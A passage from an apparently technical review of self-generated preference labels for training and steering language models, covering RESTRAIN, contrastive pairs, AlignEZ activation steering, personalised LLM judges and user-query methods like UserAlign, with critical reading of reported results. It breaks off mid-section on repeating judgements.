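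According to the paper's abstract, RESTRAIN nearly matches training with correct labels. The Qwen averages support this, but largely because of one science test, MMLU-STEM, on which RESTRAIN scored 80.9% and training with correct labels scored 73.7%. On the four mathematics tests alone, RESTRAIN averaged 46.1%, correct labels 49.0% and TTRL 40.0%. When Yu and colleagues trained on a different set of 5,000 synthetic problems, RESTRAIN instead scored lower on MMLU-STEM, with 73.4% compared with 83.6% for training on answers from another Qwen model. The abstract's largest figure, a 140.7% gain on the competition test AIME 2025, is OctoThinker's improvement from 2.7% with TTRL to 6.5% with RESTRAIN, or about one more problem in 30.

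The results also depend on choosing the settings carefully. Raising the agreement threshold from three samples to five, or doubling the penalty, clearly lowered accuracy. Yu and colleagues could see this because they had tests with known answers, but a developer without labels would have no obvious way to find the right values.

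## Preference pairs made by asking for a good and a bad answer

Contrastive prompting asks a model for a good answer and a bad one, so the ranking is set before the answers are written, whereas majority votes and confidence rewards rank answers afterwards. Self-Taught Evaluators used contrastive prompting to train a judge. The preference label is wrong whenever the model fails to follow the instruction, for instance when it is asked for a misleading answer but writes a correct one.

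The error rate therefore depends on how far the two instructions pull the answers apart. Suppose that the quality of the answers follows a bell curve with the same spread under both instructions, and that the average good answer is $d$ standard deviations better than the average bad one. The label is then right with probability

$$1-\varepsilon = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt 2}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable is below $z$. A gap of two standard deviations gives 92% correct labels, a gap of one gives 76%, and a gap of a third gives 59%.

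### Trusting the instruction or the judge

Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) tried an early version of this idea in *RLCD*. They put a short description of a harmless or a harmful response just before the point where the model starts to answer. They kept the two prompts otherwise almost identical, because any other difference could affect the answers and become part of the preference. They argued that two answers to an ordinary prompt are often so alike that a judge's choice between them is mostly noise. Asking for contrasting answers makes the labels more accurate but leaves out close comparisons.

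They tested this by having the language model judge which answer in each pair was better. They then trained LLaMA-7B separately on these judgements and on the original labels, which were set by whether the prompt had asked for a good or a bad answer. When LLaMA-7B had also produced the data, GPT-4 preferred the model trained on the original labels in 76–89% of comparisons. When the larger LLaMA-30B had produced the data, GPT-4 preferred the model trained on the original labels in only 36–55%. The small model was evidently better at writing a bad answer on request than at recognising one, while the larger model could do both.

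The instructed labels were still noisy. With data from LLaMA-7B, a preference model trained on them agreed with people on only 52.4% of harmlessness comparisons, against 35.6% for one trained by the usual method, in which the model judges two ordinary answers. On helpfulness, the figures were 64.4% and 60.6%. The comparisons came from a separate human-labelled dataset, so these figures don't measure the error rate of the instructed labels themselves.

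### From pairs to edited activations

*Alignment, Simplified* (Adila, Shin and colleagues, 2024) uses contrasting pairs without training on them. Its method, AlignEZ, steers a model, which means changing its behaviour by editing its internal activations while it runs. The paper applies AlignEZ mainly to base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions, so many of the requests for a good or a bad answer are likely to fail.

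1. For each question, the model describes how a good assistant and a bad assistant would answer. For writing tasks the prompts call the two assistants "creative" and "dull and boring". For safety tests they are "responsible and safety-first" and "malicious".
2. The model answers the question twice, following one description each time.
3. A filter discards pairs whose answers have very similar internal representations. It doesn't check which answer is better.
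4. At each layer of the network, the method records the activation at the last token of each answer. It subtracts the bad answer's activation from the good one's, which gives a difference $\delta_i$ for pair $i$.
5. Singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard way to find the main directions in a set of vectors, extracts the directions along which these differences are largest.
6. When a new question arrives, the method edits the activations in the five layers where the question overlaps most with these directions.

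The edit in the last step depends on the task. If $x$ is an activation and $\theta$ is one of the directions, scaled to length one, the two versions are

$$x \leftarrow x + \tanh(\langle x,\theta\rangle)\,\theta \qquad\text{or}\qquad x \leftarrow x - \max(0,\langle x,\theta\rangle)\,\theta$$

The left-hand edit is meant to add helpful content and uses only directions perpendicular or opposed to the question's activation. The right-hand edit is meant to remove harmful content and uses only directions along which the question's activation has a positive component. If an activation has a component of 0.5 along $\theta$, the left-hand edit changes it to 0.96 and the right-hand edit changes it to 0. If the component is −0.5, the left-hand edit changes it to −0.96 and the right-hand edit leaves it unchanged.

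The model's descriptions of good and bad assistants sometimes strayed from the task. For mathematics, one of Llama 3.1 8B's typical descriptions of a good answer was that it should convince the user of the assistant's ethics. In the safety tests, one typical description of a bad answer was that it should show a commitment to protecting animals. Pairs built on such descriptions may differ in ways that have little to do with the quality the developer wants.

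### How often the good answer was better

Adila and colleagues checked the pairs by having a separate reward model score both answers. In the paper's main table, which covers two of the four models, the answer meant to be good scored higher in 55.8% to 71.8% of pairs. The full results, in an appendix, range from 46.4% to 73.6% and average 60.9%. If the reward model's scores are treated as correct, the average error rate is about 39%. By the formula of Chowdhury and colleagues, a developer using such labels for DPO would need about 21 times as many pairs as with clean labels, assuming the errors were independent.

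One row of the main table seems to contradict the paper's claim that good answers always scored higher on average. For Llama 3.2 1B on writing, it lists an average of 0.38 for the good answers and 0.40 for the bad ones. The appendix lists 0.420 and 0.401 for the same case, so the 0.38 is probably a misprint. In the appendix, the intended answer won only 46.4% of the time for Llama 3.2 3B on the safety tests, but that row repeats the 1B model's average scores exactly, so it may contain a copying error.

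As the number of generated pairs grew, the good answers scored lower, the gap between good and bad answers narrowed, and the answers became more alike. Adila and colleagues conclude that producing such data in bulk for DPO would probably be counterproductive, though they infer this from the falling quality and not from a training run. More data usually helps when errors are independent, but it helps less if each new batch is worse than the last. The same group later adapted the method to individual users in *Personalize Your LLM* (Zhang, Adila and colleagues, 2025), which lists the quality of the self-generated pairs as a key limitation.

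### Why swapped answers may matter less for steering

An error rate of 39% might seem too high for the method to work at all. But SVD handles a wrong label differently from DPO. Its leading direction is the one that maximises

$$\sum_i \langle \theta, \delta_i\rangle^2$$

Swapping the two answers in a pair turns $\delta_i$ into $-\delta_i$, and squaring removes the minus sign, so the labels have no effect on the directions in the method as the paper describes it. A model that always wrote a bad answer when asked for a good one, and vice versa, would produce the same directions. This follows from the published formulas, but the code may fix the sign of each direction in a way the paper omits.

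If the derivation holds, the answers in each pair need to differ along a useful direction, but it doesn't matter which one is the good answer. The drawback is that the edit contains no information about which end of the direction is good. The version with tanh enlarges whatever component the activation already has along that direction, so it helps only if that component already points toward the good end.

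Other steering methods do depend on the labels. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes a common one, Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), which averages the differences and adds the result to the activations. If a share ε of the pairs is swapped at random, the expected mean shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ε but keeps its direction.

Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, tested this kind of steering on three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, with 800 training pairs for each of six behaviours. Swapping the labels in up to 10–20% of the pairs made little difference, but steering became clearly weaker beyond that. The swaps mostly shortened the steering vector and barely changed its direction, as the formula predicts, so a developer could recover most of the effect by steering more strongly.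 Replacing some of the pairs with pairs for a different behaviour did more damage, because it turned the vector towards that behaviour. The researchers introduced these errors deliberately, whereas a model's own failures to follow instructions may well have a common pattern, and might then act more like the replaced pairs than the swapped ones.

### What the theorems assume

Adila and colleagues also prove two theorems about the extracted directions. They treat each direction as a signal, which captures the intended concept, plus noise, which captures everything else. When the signal is strong and the noise is weak, removing a harmful direction leaves less of the harmful concept, and adding a helpful direction strengthens the helpful concept. If the signal makes up half of a direction's squared length, removal leaves at most half of the harmful concept on average, plus a small term from the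 other directions, and addition increases the helpful concept by at least half.

The proofs treat an activation as a sum of separate concepts at right angles to each other. They also drop the nonlinear functions from the edit, consider only the last layer, and assume the helpful and harmful directions are already known. Most importantly, they assume that the noise is random and averages to zero. If the bad answers are also consistently shorter or ruder, the directions will contain a fixed amount of brevity or rudeness, and the theorems don't cover that case. The theorems also don't establish how accurate the pairs must be to produce a strong signal.

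### Results on four models

GPT-4 compared the steered model's answers with those of the unsteered base model. The net win is the percentage of comparisons the steered model won minus the percentage it lost. Each cell below gives the share of pairs in which the intended answer scored higher, followed by the net win.

| Task | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral-Nemo 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
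| Mathematics and coding | 69.9%, +2.6 | 70.5%, +19.9 | 62.0%, +9.7 | 53.4%, +11.3 |
| Commonsense reasoning | 59.9%, +3.3 | 57.1%, +7.2 | 58.8%, +12.1 | 64.4%, +17.4 |
| Writing | 56.2%, +7.5 | 56.4%, +4.4 | 63.0%, +8.7 | 55.2%, 0.0 |
| Safety tests | 55.8%, −2.2 | 46.4%, +3.3 | 71.8%, +9.2 | 73.6%, +1.0 |

The mean net win was 7.2 points, with gains in 14 of the 16 cases. More accurate pairs did not reliably bring larger gains. The correlation between pair accuracy and net win is about 0.27, which could easily be chance with 16 cases. The most accurate pairs, for the 12B model on the safety tests, gave a net win of only one point, because 93% of the comparisons were ties. One would expect a weak correlation if the order of the answers doesn't affect the directions, though differences between the tasks could also hide a real effect.

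The paper compares AlignEZ with CAA and another steering method, ITI, both of which used human preference data. ITI improved 12 of the 16 cases and CAA only nine. AlignEZ was more consistent than CAA, but CAA's net wins average slightly more, at 7.4 points, because a few large gains made up for its failures. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of self-generated labels, because AlignEZ also made new pairs for each task. The human data consisted of general conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, even when the test was mathematics.

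GPT-4 judged the answers without an answer key, and in two of the paper's four examples of improvement the steered model's answer is wrong. In one, a customer buys books worth $280 in total. The base model's answer is $250 and the steered model's is $380. In the other, David has three sisters with one brother each, so he has no brothers. The base model answers three, and the steered model responds that the question can't be answered. The net wins in mathematics and reasoning may partly reflect GPT-4 favouring answers that sound more careful.

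On two arithmetic benchmarks with known answers, AlignEZ improved small DeepSeek-R1 models by only 0.6 to 1.9 points. For these tests, Adila and colleagues asked for step-by-step and direct answers instead of good and bad ones. Steering helped a Mistral model more. That model had been trained with DPO on 1% of a public preference dataset, and steering raised it to the level of one trained on 25%.

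### Steering towards several preferences

A developer can extract a separate direction for each preference and vary how strongly each one applies. Adila and colleagues did this with Llama 3.2 3B for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. Changing these strengths shifted the model smoothly between helpfulness and humour, and between harmlessness and humour. It had little effect on the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, because their directions were too similar.

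Changing the weights on helpfulness and harmlessness has less effect when their directions overlap. If the weights are $\alpha$ for helpfulness and $1-\alpha$ for harmlessness, and the cosine between the two directions is $c$, the total push towards helpfulness is $\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,c$. At a cosine of zero, raising $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.9 raises the push from 0.1 to 0.9. At a cosine of 0.9 (an invented figure), the push rises only from 0.91 to 0.99. The overlap may come from the pairs, since a model asked for a bad assistant's answer is likely to write something both useless and harmful. The measurement may add to the overlap, because the same reward model scored both qualities.

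When Adila and colleagues applied all three sets of directions together, the steered base model scored higher than a preference-trained version of the same model that was instructed to be helpful, harmless and humorous. Later work on combining preferences is less encouraging. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) had two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters write answers with and without each of 36 style traits. An outside judge then discarded the answers that had not followed the instruction, which should have removed most of the wrong labels.

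Steering worked well for some traits, such as bullet points and a formal tone, and poorly for others, such as rhyme. Many vectors were extracted using short questions and had a weaker effect when the models wrote summaries and emails. Applying two vectors at once lowered the expression of the traits by 16 to 40 points out of 100, depending on the model and how the vectors were combined. With four vectors, most methods of combining them no longer produced the traits at all. These vectors were averages of activations, whereas AlignEZ uses SVD directions, so the results may not carry over fully to AlignEZ.

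*AntiPaSTO* (2026) generates no answers during training, so none can be mislabelled. It pairs prompts that differ only in a short phrase, such as one telling the model that it is honest, and stops the model before it begins to answer. It then uses gradient descent to learn an edit from the difference between the two prompts' activations. The method still relies on the model responding to the phrase as intended, because that response is the training signal.

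## How judgement errors shape personalised behaviour

The gold labels in earlier sections were meant to apply to everyone. When the aim is to suit one user, the gold label is that user's choice, so the answer most people would prefer may be wrong.

An assistant usually produces a preference label for a user in several steps and can make a mistake at each. Suppose a user from Texas once asked for a chilli recipe and now wants ideas for dinner. The assistant infers that the user likes spicy food, though one request is too little evidence. It then adds to the user's profile the stereotype that Texans like beef, although this user is a vegetarian. When it compares two suggestions and the profile doesn't settle which one the user would prefer, it picks the one it would rate higher for anybody, so the label reflects its own taste. Training on that label moves later answers further towards that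 taste. Even with a correct profile, the assistant can apply a preference where it isn't relevant, for instance by suggesting spicy food to a user with an upset stomach.

Zhang, Rossi and colleagues (2024), in *Personalization of Large Language Models*, distinguish three levels at which a system can adapt: the individual user, a persona representing a group of similar users, and the general public. Adapting to individuals takes the most data. A system with only a few messages from a user may fall back on the group, which risks stereotyping the user, or on the public, which replaces the user's taste with the common one.

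In CHAMELEON, Zhang and colleagues use self-generated data to adapt AlignEZ, the steering method from the previous section, to individual users. The model reads a selection of a user's past activity and describes the user's preferences, then describes a neutral style. As in AlignEZ, it then writes one answer for each description. In the paper's illustration, the personalised answer tags a film as "action" and the neutral one tags it as "crime". Steering then doubles the part of each activation that lies along the personalised direction and removes the part along the neutral one. The method uses no human labels, so if the model's description of the user is wrong, the personalised answer may be wrong too.

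CHAMELEON raised a Mistral model's accuracy at predicting users' film tags from 19.8% to 39.6%. For users with no history, steering the model with data from 100 other people gave an accuracy of 36.3%. The two tests used different users, so the comparison is rough, but most of the gain doesn't seem to depend on data about the individual user. The model may have learned how people in general tag films.

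### Does it help to infer a persona first?

Tang, Akyürek and colleagues (2025), in *WikiPersonas*, tested whether a small model benefits from writing down who the user is before it answers. They chose 50 famous people whose views GPT-4 could plausibly guess. Zephyr-7B, an open model, wrote several answers to questions each person might ask. GPT-4 was given the person's name and picked the answer that person would presumably like best. Human annotators agreed with 78% of these choices. The gold labels therefore came from GPT-4's idea of each person, not from the people themselves.

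Zephyr then saw a few of a person's preferred answers, without the name, and wrote two paragraphs about that person's background and preferences. The researchers compared this description with a reference that GPT-4 had written knowing the name. The average word overlap was 0.23 with the right person's reference and 0.22 with a randomly chosen person's, so Zephyr's description contained almost nothing specific to the person. GPT-4 did a little better without the name, at 0.29 and 0.26.

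Even GPT-4's description didn't help Zephyr when the researchers simply added it to the prompt. On 100 questions, two for each person, GPT-4 served as judge and preferred the answers written without the description by 55% to 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The result changed when Tang and colleagues trained the model to use such descriptions. They applied DPO to many people's preferences, with a description at the start of each prompt, and tested the model on people left out of the training. With a description, the trained model won 64% of comparisons against the original Zephyr without one, and 68% against itself without one. Without a description, it won only 47% against the original Zephyr. A small model can therefore benefit from an inferred persona, but it needs training to do so. In a separate test of ranking answers, descriptions by GPT-4, a stronger model, helped the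 trained model more than descriptions by Zephyr, which helped more than the raw examples.

### Judging on a user's behalf

A personalised judge reads a user's profile and two answers, then predicts which answer the user would choose. *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024) tested several models in this role on four datasets. The gold labels came from people's statements about themselves or their choices, and random guessing would match them half the time.

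| Dataset | Contents | GPT-4's agreement with the gold label |
|---|---|---|
| Personal Reddit | 500 posts, with facts about their authors | 94.6% |
| PRISM | Feedback on chatbot conversations from 1,500 people in 75 countries | 72.8% |
| OpinionQA | Answers to 1,498 survey questions from the Pew Research Center | 63.5% |
| Empathetic Conversation | 1,000 essays written in response to news articles | 59.1% |

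The average is 72.5%, but it falls to 65.1% without the Reddit dataset. Dong and colleagues point out that this dataset mainly requires matching a text to an explicit fact about its author, which is more like reading comprehension than predicting taste.

People did about as well as GPT-4 when given the same profiles. On 300 OpinionQA cases, the majority verdict of three crowd workers matched the user 63.3% of the time, compared with 62.3% for GPT-4. So much of the difficulty seems to come from the profiles. Dong and colleagues call this problem persona sparsity. Knowing that someone is a doctor, for example, reveals little about which drinks they like.

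They then asked the judge to state its certainty from 1 to 100 and counted scores of 80 or more as high. On PRISM, GPT-4 matched the user in about 90% of its 120 high-certainty verdicts and 70% of the rest. On OpinionQA, the figures were about 80% of 480 high-certainty verdicts and 60% of the rest. On the essays, only four verdicts reached the threshold. Weaker models' stated certainty was a less reliable guide to their accuracy. GPT-3.5 was right on 56.8% of its high-certainty OpinionQA verdicts and 57.8% of the others, so filtering by certainty would not have improved its accuracy.

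A smaller set of more accurate verdicts is clearly useful for evaluation, but the benefit for training is less certain because the filter discards more than four-fifths of the labels. Under Chowdhury and colleagues' formula, all 3,015 of GPT-4's OpinionQA labels are equivalent to about 220 clean ones, while the 480 high-certainty labels are equivalent to about 175. On PRISM, the filter reduces the clean-label equivalent from about 206 to 77. If the errors are independent, a developer would do better to keep every label. Filtering makes more sense if the uncertain verdicts share a bias, such as a stereotype, that more data would not remove.

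Dong and colleagues also removed most of each profile to see which facts mattered. On PRISM, their counts imply that GPT-4 matched the user's choice 72.7% of the time, whether it had the full profile or knew only the user's religion. They explain that one of the two answers was often better regardless of who was asking. A judge can therefore score well on PRISM while ignoring the user.

The profile mattered more on OpinionQA, where agreement fell from 63.4% with all the facts to 61.2% with only education, location and ethnicity, and to 58.8% with only religion. With only those three facts, GPT-4 still made 239 high-certainty judgements, and 83% of them were right. Inferring a person's opinion from their group can therefore work fairly often, but it fails for people who disagree with their group.

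*Know It, Act on It* (2026) tests how well assistants serve users whose preferences go against stereotype. Without access to the users' stated preferences, assistants gave answers that suited them only 1.2% of the time, the lowest rate among five types of preference. With access, the best system scored 67.0% on the benchmark's measure of how often assistants use such preferences. Telling the assistant directly helps a lot, though many answers still follow what it would have expected.

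### Newer judges, and whose verdict counts

More recent measurements of judge accuracy range from chance to 90%, largely because they use different gold labels. *Test-Time Personalization* (2026) tests Qwen3-4B, which is similar in size to many of the self-judging models in earlier sections. Given a description of the user, it picked the better of two candidate headlines 49.9% of the time, where the better headline was the one that shared more words with what the user had written. At this accuracy, the factor 1 − 2ε is almost zero, so the labels would carry almost no training signal. A reward model trained on the users' data chose headlines that scored 15.5% higher than a random pick, so the data did contain useful information. The prompted judge's picks scored only 1.3% higher than random.

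Much larger judges also predict real users' verdicts poorly. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), four judges predicted whether people would be satisfied with research reports written for them. The judges saw the same papers and the same highlighted passages as the users, but did no better than always predicting the more common verdict. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports a rank correlation of only about 0.3 between people's ratings of personalised answers and scores from judges such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Trained annotators agreed only moderately with each other, which limits how high the correlation could have been.

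*Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026) reports 90% agreement between a judge and human annotators on 419 pairs of answers. The annotators were nine graduate students working from the users' profiles, rather than the users themselves. The judge and the students therefore interpreted the profiles similarly, which they would also do if they shared a stereotype.

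In *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote two answers to each of 2,830 questions from real users, one that met the user's own criteria and one that deliberately avoided them. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 75.9% accuracy in its best subject area. The judges did not see the user's profile in the main test, because including it in raw form made standard reward models less accurate. The 75.9% therefore measures how often a judge that knows nothing about the user prefers the answer the user wants.

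Ma and colleagues attribute this to overlap between the users' criteria and general standards of quality. Human raters also found the rejected answers somewhat less helpful in general, scoring them 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.9 to 5.0 for the preferred ones. Reward models designed for personalisation did no better, with accuracies of 49% to 68%, although the researchers had to adapt them to a dataset with only one question per user.

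A judge can also reward responses that only appear personalised. *APM* (2026) prompted Qwen3.5-27B to write as if it knew the user well, but gave it no information about the user. The judge's score for personalisation rose by 369%. Training on these scores could teach a model to sound familiar with its users without learning anything about them.

### How a good average can fail a minority

Suppose 80% of users share a common taste and the other 20% want the opposite. A judge is right 90% of the time for the first group and 30% of the time for the second. Its average accuracy is

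$$0.8\times 0.9 + 0.2\times 0.3 = 0.78$$

This is better than GPT-4's average in the study by Dong and colleagues. But the factor 1 − 2ε, which gives the average strength and direction of the first training step, must be calculated separately for each group. It is 0.8 for the majority and −0.4 for the minority, so an assistant that trains on labels made for a minority user moves away from what that user wants.

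More labels from the same judge would only reinforce this.

The judge in this example uses the profile, choosing the common answer 90% of the time for majority users and 70% of the time for minority users. But this adjustment is too small. Training for minority users still moves in the wrong direction as long as the judge's accuracy for them is below 50%.

A better average doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The table compares the original judge with two improved versions.

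| Judge | Accuracy, majority | Accuracy, minority | Average accuracy | 1 − 2ε, majority | 1 − 2ε, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 30% | 78% | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| Better on the common taste | 95% | 30% | 82% | 0.9 | −0.4 |
| Better on the minority taste | 90% | 50% | 82% | 0.8 | 0 |

Both improved judges average 82%, so a developer who saw only the averages could not tell them apart. But one still trains the minority's assistants in the wrong direction, while the other no longer does so but does not yet help them. If all users share one model that cannot distinguish the groups, the overall factor is 0.56, and the model learns the majority's taste.

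Real users differ in more complicated ways than this. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) ranked language models separately for each of 115 active users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. The average correlation between these individual rankings and the ranking for all users combined was only 0.04 with one statistical method and 0.43 with another. Rankings based on one person's votes are noisy, which also lowers the correlation, so these figures probably exaggerate the differences in taste. They still suggest that the combined ranking poorly predicts many individuals' preferences.

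Results from Tang and colleagues suggest that putting better information in the prompt may not be enough for the users a model serves worst. In a test on ten of their famous people, they gave the untrained Zephyr either the person's name or an accurate description. Results improved somewhat on average, but not for the people on whom the model had done worst. After the model had learned to use descriptions, better descriptions made results more even across people.

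### True preferences in the wrong place

An assistant can have an accurate record of a user's taste and still give a bad answer. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for audio to fall asleep to. The assistant retrieves this preference from its memory because the request is also about music, and recommends fast tracks.

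The RPEval benchmark pairs everyday requests with remembered preferences. For each pair, the assistant must decide whether to ignore the preference, mix suggestions based on it with general ones, or offer only suggestions that fit it. GPT-4.1 generated the data, and people checked a final test set of 953 cases. The researchers also scored written answers for five kinds of error.

| Error | What the assistant does |
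|---|---|
| Filter bubble | Offers only suggestions that fit the preference when general ones would also be suitable |
| Redundant information | Mixes both kinds of suggestion when the user wants only one |
| Under-personalisation | Leaves out a preference that matters |
| Low feasibility | Suggests something impractical, such as lively music for sleeping |
| Verbose generation | Repeats itself, for example by restating the preference |

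Filter bubbles and redundant information were common, while under-personalisation was rare. The models' choices show the same imbalance. These are the shares of correct decisions when the assistant had one preference to consider:

| | Should ignore it | Should offer both kinds | Should follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86% | 100% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 84% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 78% | 82% |
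| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 34% | 96% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 58% | 82% |

When several preferences were in memory, people handled all of them correctly in 73% of cases and the models in only 2–6%. Feng and colleagues say that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. The results for the three larger models fit this claim, but the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, did worst, so the evidence for a general trend is weak.

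One proposed explanation for why irrelevant preferences affect a model's answers is attraction bias, the tendency to reuse words and styles already in the prompt. When a user asked for a gift for a cat, irrelevant preferences in memory made words such as "reunion" and "lively" more probable, and the answer drifted towards a party. If this is right, the problem begins as soon as a preference enters the prompt. Asking the model to check whether each preference is relevant may not help, and could even draw more attention to the irrelevant ones. On a set of failures from a commercial assistant, adding such a reminder lowered the share of cases handled entirely correctly from 48.2% to 12.6%.

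Their remedy, RP-Reasoner, works backwards from how the user phrased the request. It considers each way the user might want the preference applied, $i$, given the request $q$ and the remembered preferences $m$:

$$P(i\mid q,m)\;\propto\;P(q\mid i,m)\,P(i\mid m)$$

The first factor on the right is the probability that the user would phrase the request this way if they had that intention. A user who wanted sleep music with a strong beat would probably have said so, which counts against applying the preference. The second is the probability that this user has that intention, judged before the model sees the request. The model can't compute these probabilities reliably, so the method ranks the possible intentions on each factor and picks the one with the best combined rank.

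Of the cases the commercial assistant failed, RP-Reasoner got 73.4% entirely right. The paper describes this as resolving about 80% of them, but the same model with an ordinary prompt already got 48.2% right. On RPEval itself, RP-Reasoner handled every preference correctly in only 24.0% of cases, though this was much better than the 6.7% for the best of the simpler prompts.

If a judge has the same remembered preferences in its prompt, attraction bias might also lead it to favour the answer that mentions them, and training would then strengthen the habit. RPEval doesn't test this, but *PersEvalBench* (2026) tests whether judges notice when an answer uses too much or too little personal information. On 100 scenarios, Kimi K2.5 caught 70.0% of the answers that used too much, but it also wrongly flagged 26% of the answers that used the right amount. Two people caught only 56.3% on average and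 wrongly flagged 5.5%. They caught 94.4% of the answers that used too little, compared with 63.9% for Kimi K2.5. People may therefore be a less reliable source of gold labels for excessive personalisation than the RPEval results suggest.

### How a wrong profile can appear correct

Users can correct a wrong profile through their choices only if the system offers them alternatives. *The Personalization Paradox* (Ontañón and Zhu, 2021) describes a viewer whose Netflix profile wrongly indicates that they like only science fiction. Netflix then recommends only science fiction, so the viewer watches it, and the viewing history seems to confirm the profile.

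Suppose the viewer likes science fiction and documentaries equally, but the system shows nine science fiction films for every documentary. If the viewer picks at random, about nine in ten choices will be science fiction. A system that only counts choices will treat this as further evidence for its mistaken estimate that the viewer prefers science fiction. It could correct the error by dividing the number of choices in each genre by the number of times it offered that genre, which would show equal popularity. This correction doesn't work if the system never offers a documentary, because it then has no data on how often the viewer would choose one.

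Personalisation is especially easy to get wrong with self-generated preference pairs, because the model writes both answers. If it writes both to suit the same mistaken profile of the user, even a real user's choice between them cannot contradict that profile. The choice correctly labels that pair, but it doesn't show that the user would have preferred something else to both.

Ontañón and Zhu describe a second problem, in which the profile is right at first but personalisation changes the user. A viewer who did like science fiction may grow tired of seeing nothing else and start to prefer documentaries. The system would then be adapting to a taste it had helped to change.

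They offer little experimental evidence for the loop. They cite a 2020 study by Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos, which found that predictive text led people to write shorter and more predictable text. This shows that a system's suggestions can change what users do, but not that a wrong profile confirms itself. Their own exercise app, which showed users other people's step counts for comparison, doesn't test the loop either, because they deliberately left out features such as competition that might have created one. They acknowledge that this may have made the app less motivating. As one remedy, they suggest starting with a neutral period, in which the system learns about the user before adapting. Further research would have to show whether tastes measured in that period still apply afterwards.

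### Asking the user

A system can avoid much of this guesswork by asking the user. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) presents UserAlign, which shows the user pairs of answers and uses their choices to find the best answer. It doesn't retrain the model or need a user profile.

1. The model writes a pool of answers to the user's question, 20 for text or 40 for images. For half of them, it first thinks of different interests that users might have.
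2. UserAlign represents each answer as a list of numbers, its features, and the user's taste as a list of weights on those features.
3. It picks the answer that best fits its current estimate of the user's taste. It then finds the answer that could beat this one by the most under some taste still consistent with the user's choices.
4. The user chooses between the two, and UserAlign rules out every taste that would have led to the opposite choice.
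5. It repeats the last two steps until no remaining taste would make another answer much better, or until it reaches a set number of questions.

The probability that the user prefers answer $y$ to answer $y'$ follows the Bradley–Terry model, as in DPO:

$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(\langle\theta,\;\phi(y)-\phi(y')\rangle\big)$$

where $\phi(y)$ is the list of features, $\theta$ is the list of weights, and the angle brackets again denote the inner product. One experiment on food used only two features, how spicy a dish is and how far it relies on plant protein. If two dishes differ only in spiciness and the user picks the milder one, UserAlign rules out every taste with a positive weight on spice, which is half of the possibilities. Five such choices can distinguish at most 32 cases, so five is the minimum needed to be sure of finding the best of 20 answers.

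UserAlign is fast because it treats every choice as free of error. A version that allowed for mistakes, and for which the researchers could prove guarantees, needed many more questions. But when the method assumes no errors, one careless choice can rule out the user's true taste. The researchers defend this assumption by arguing that people's preferences are usually clear and stable within a short session about a single question.

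They tested the method with 960 people on food questions and image requests. Some participants followed their own taste, while others played an assigned persona. At the end, each participant compared the selected answer with the model's default answer. The table shows how often the selected answer won. "Random questions" means the system asked the same number of questions but chose the pairs at random.

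| Task | Questions | Answer picked at random | Random questions | UserAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, own taste | 5 | 43.8% | 73.3% | 79.2% |
| Food, own taste | 10 | 43.8% | 76.7% | 85.8% |
| Food, assigned persona | 5 | 44.2% | 71.7% | 82.5% |
| Food, assigned persona | 10 | 44.2% | 78.3% | 89.2% |
| Images, own taste | 10 | 42.3% | 78.3% | 79.8% |
| Images, own taste | 20 | 42.3% | 79.2% | 82.4% |
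| Images, assigned persona | 10 | 46.9% | 75.6% | 81.7% |
| Images, assigned persona | 20 | 46.9% | 81.5% | 90.0% |

Most of the improvement comes from asking questions, even random ones. When people chose food to their own taste, five random questions raised the win rate by about 30 points, and choosing the questions carefully added another 6. When people chose images to their own taste, carefully chosen questions beat random ones by only 2 to 3 points, which is within the margin of error. Participants had also just chosen between answers from the same pool, so some may have favoured an answer in the final comparison because they had already picked it.

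The human study matters because most of the researchers' other experiments used simulated users, and a simulated user is itself a personalised judge. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026), for example, a language model plays 1,050 students who choose between answers from different personas. When another model played the students, only 79% kept the same favourite persona. A method can therefore appear to learn users' tastes when it has partly learned the taste of the model that plays them.

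Asking doesn't remove the feedback loop completely, because users can still choose only from the answers in the pool. Writing half of the pool for different interests makes it more likely that something will suit them. The larger drawback is the effort required of users. UserAlign treats every request separately, so they would have to make another five or ten choices for tomorrow's dinner. Pădurean and colleagues suggest reducing this effort by using a person's answers to earlier questions. The system would then need to work out which old preferences apply to the new request, and the models in RPEval did this badly.

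## How to test and improve self-generated labels

Having people label every pair would avoid many of these errors, but it would remove the main reason for using self-generated data. Cheaper remedies exist, but each corrects only some kinds of error.

| Problem | Possible remedy | What the remedy misses |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts vary from run to run | Repeat the judgement and take a vote | Errors the judge makes every time |
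| Different answers get the same score | Use a finer score | Differences in the wrong direction |
| Rankings change between rounds | Give unstable labels less weight | Errors on which the rankings agree |
| The judge lacks skill | Train it to judge | Biases in its training labels |
| The judge lacks information | Give it search or other tools | Errors the tools don't reveal |
| Wrong labels favour one kind of answer | Compare them with gold labels | Traits that nobody checks |

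### Repeating a judgement

Suppose a judge has a 70% chance of being right on every pair, and its errors vary independently from run to run. The majority of five verdicts is right when at least three of them are right, which happens about 84% of the time:

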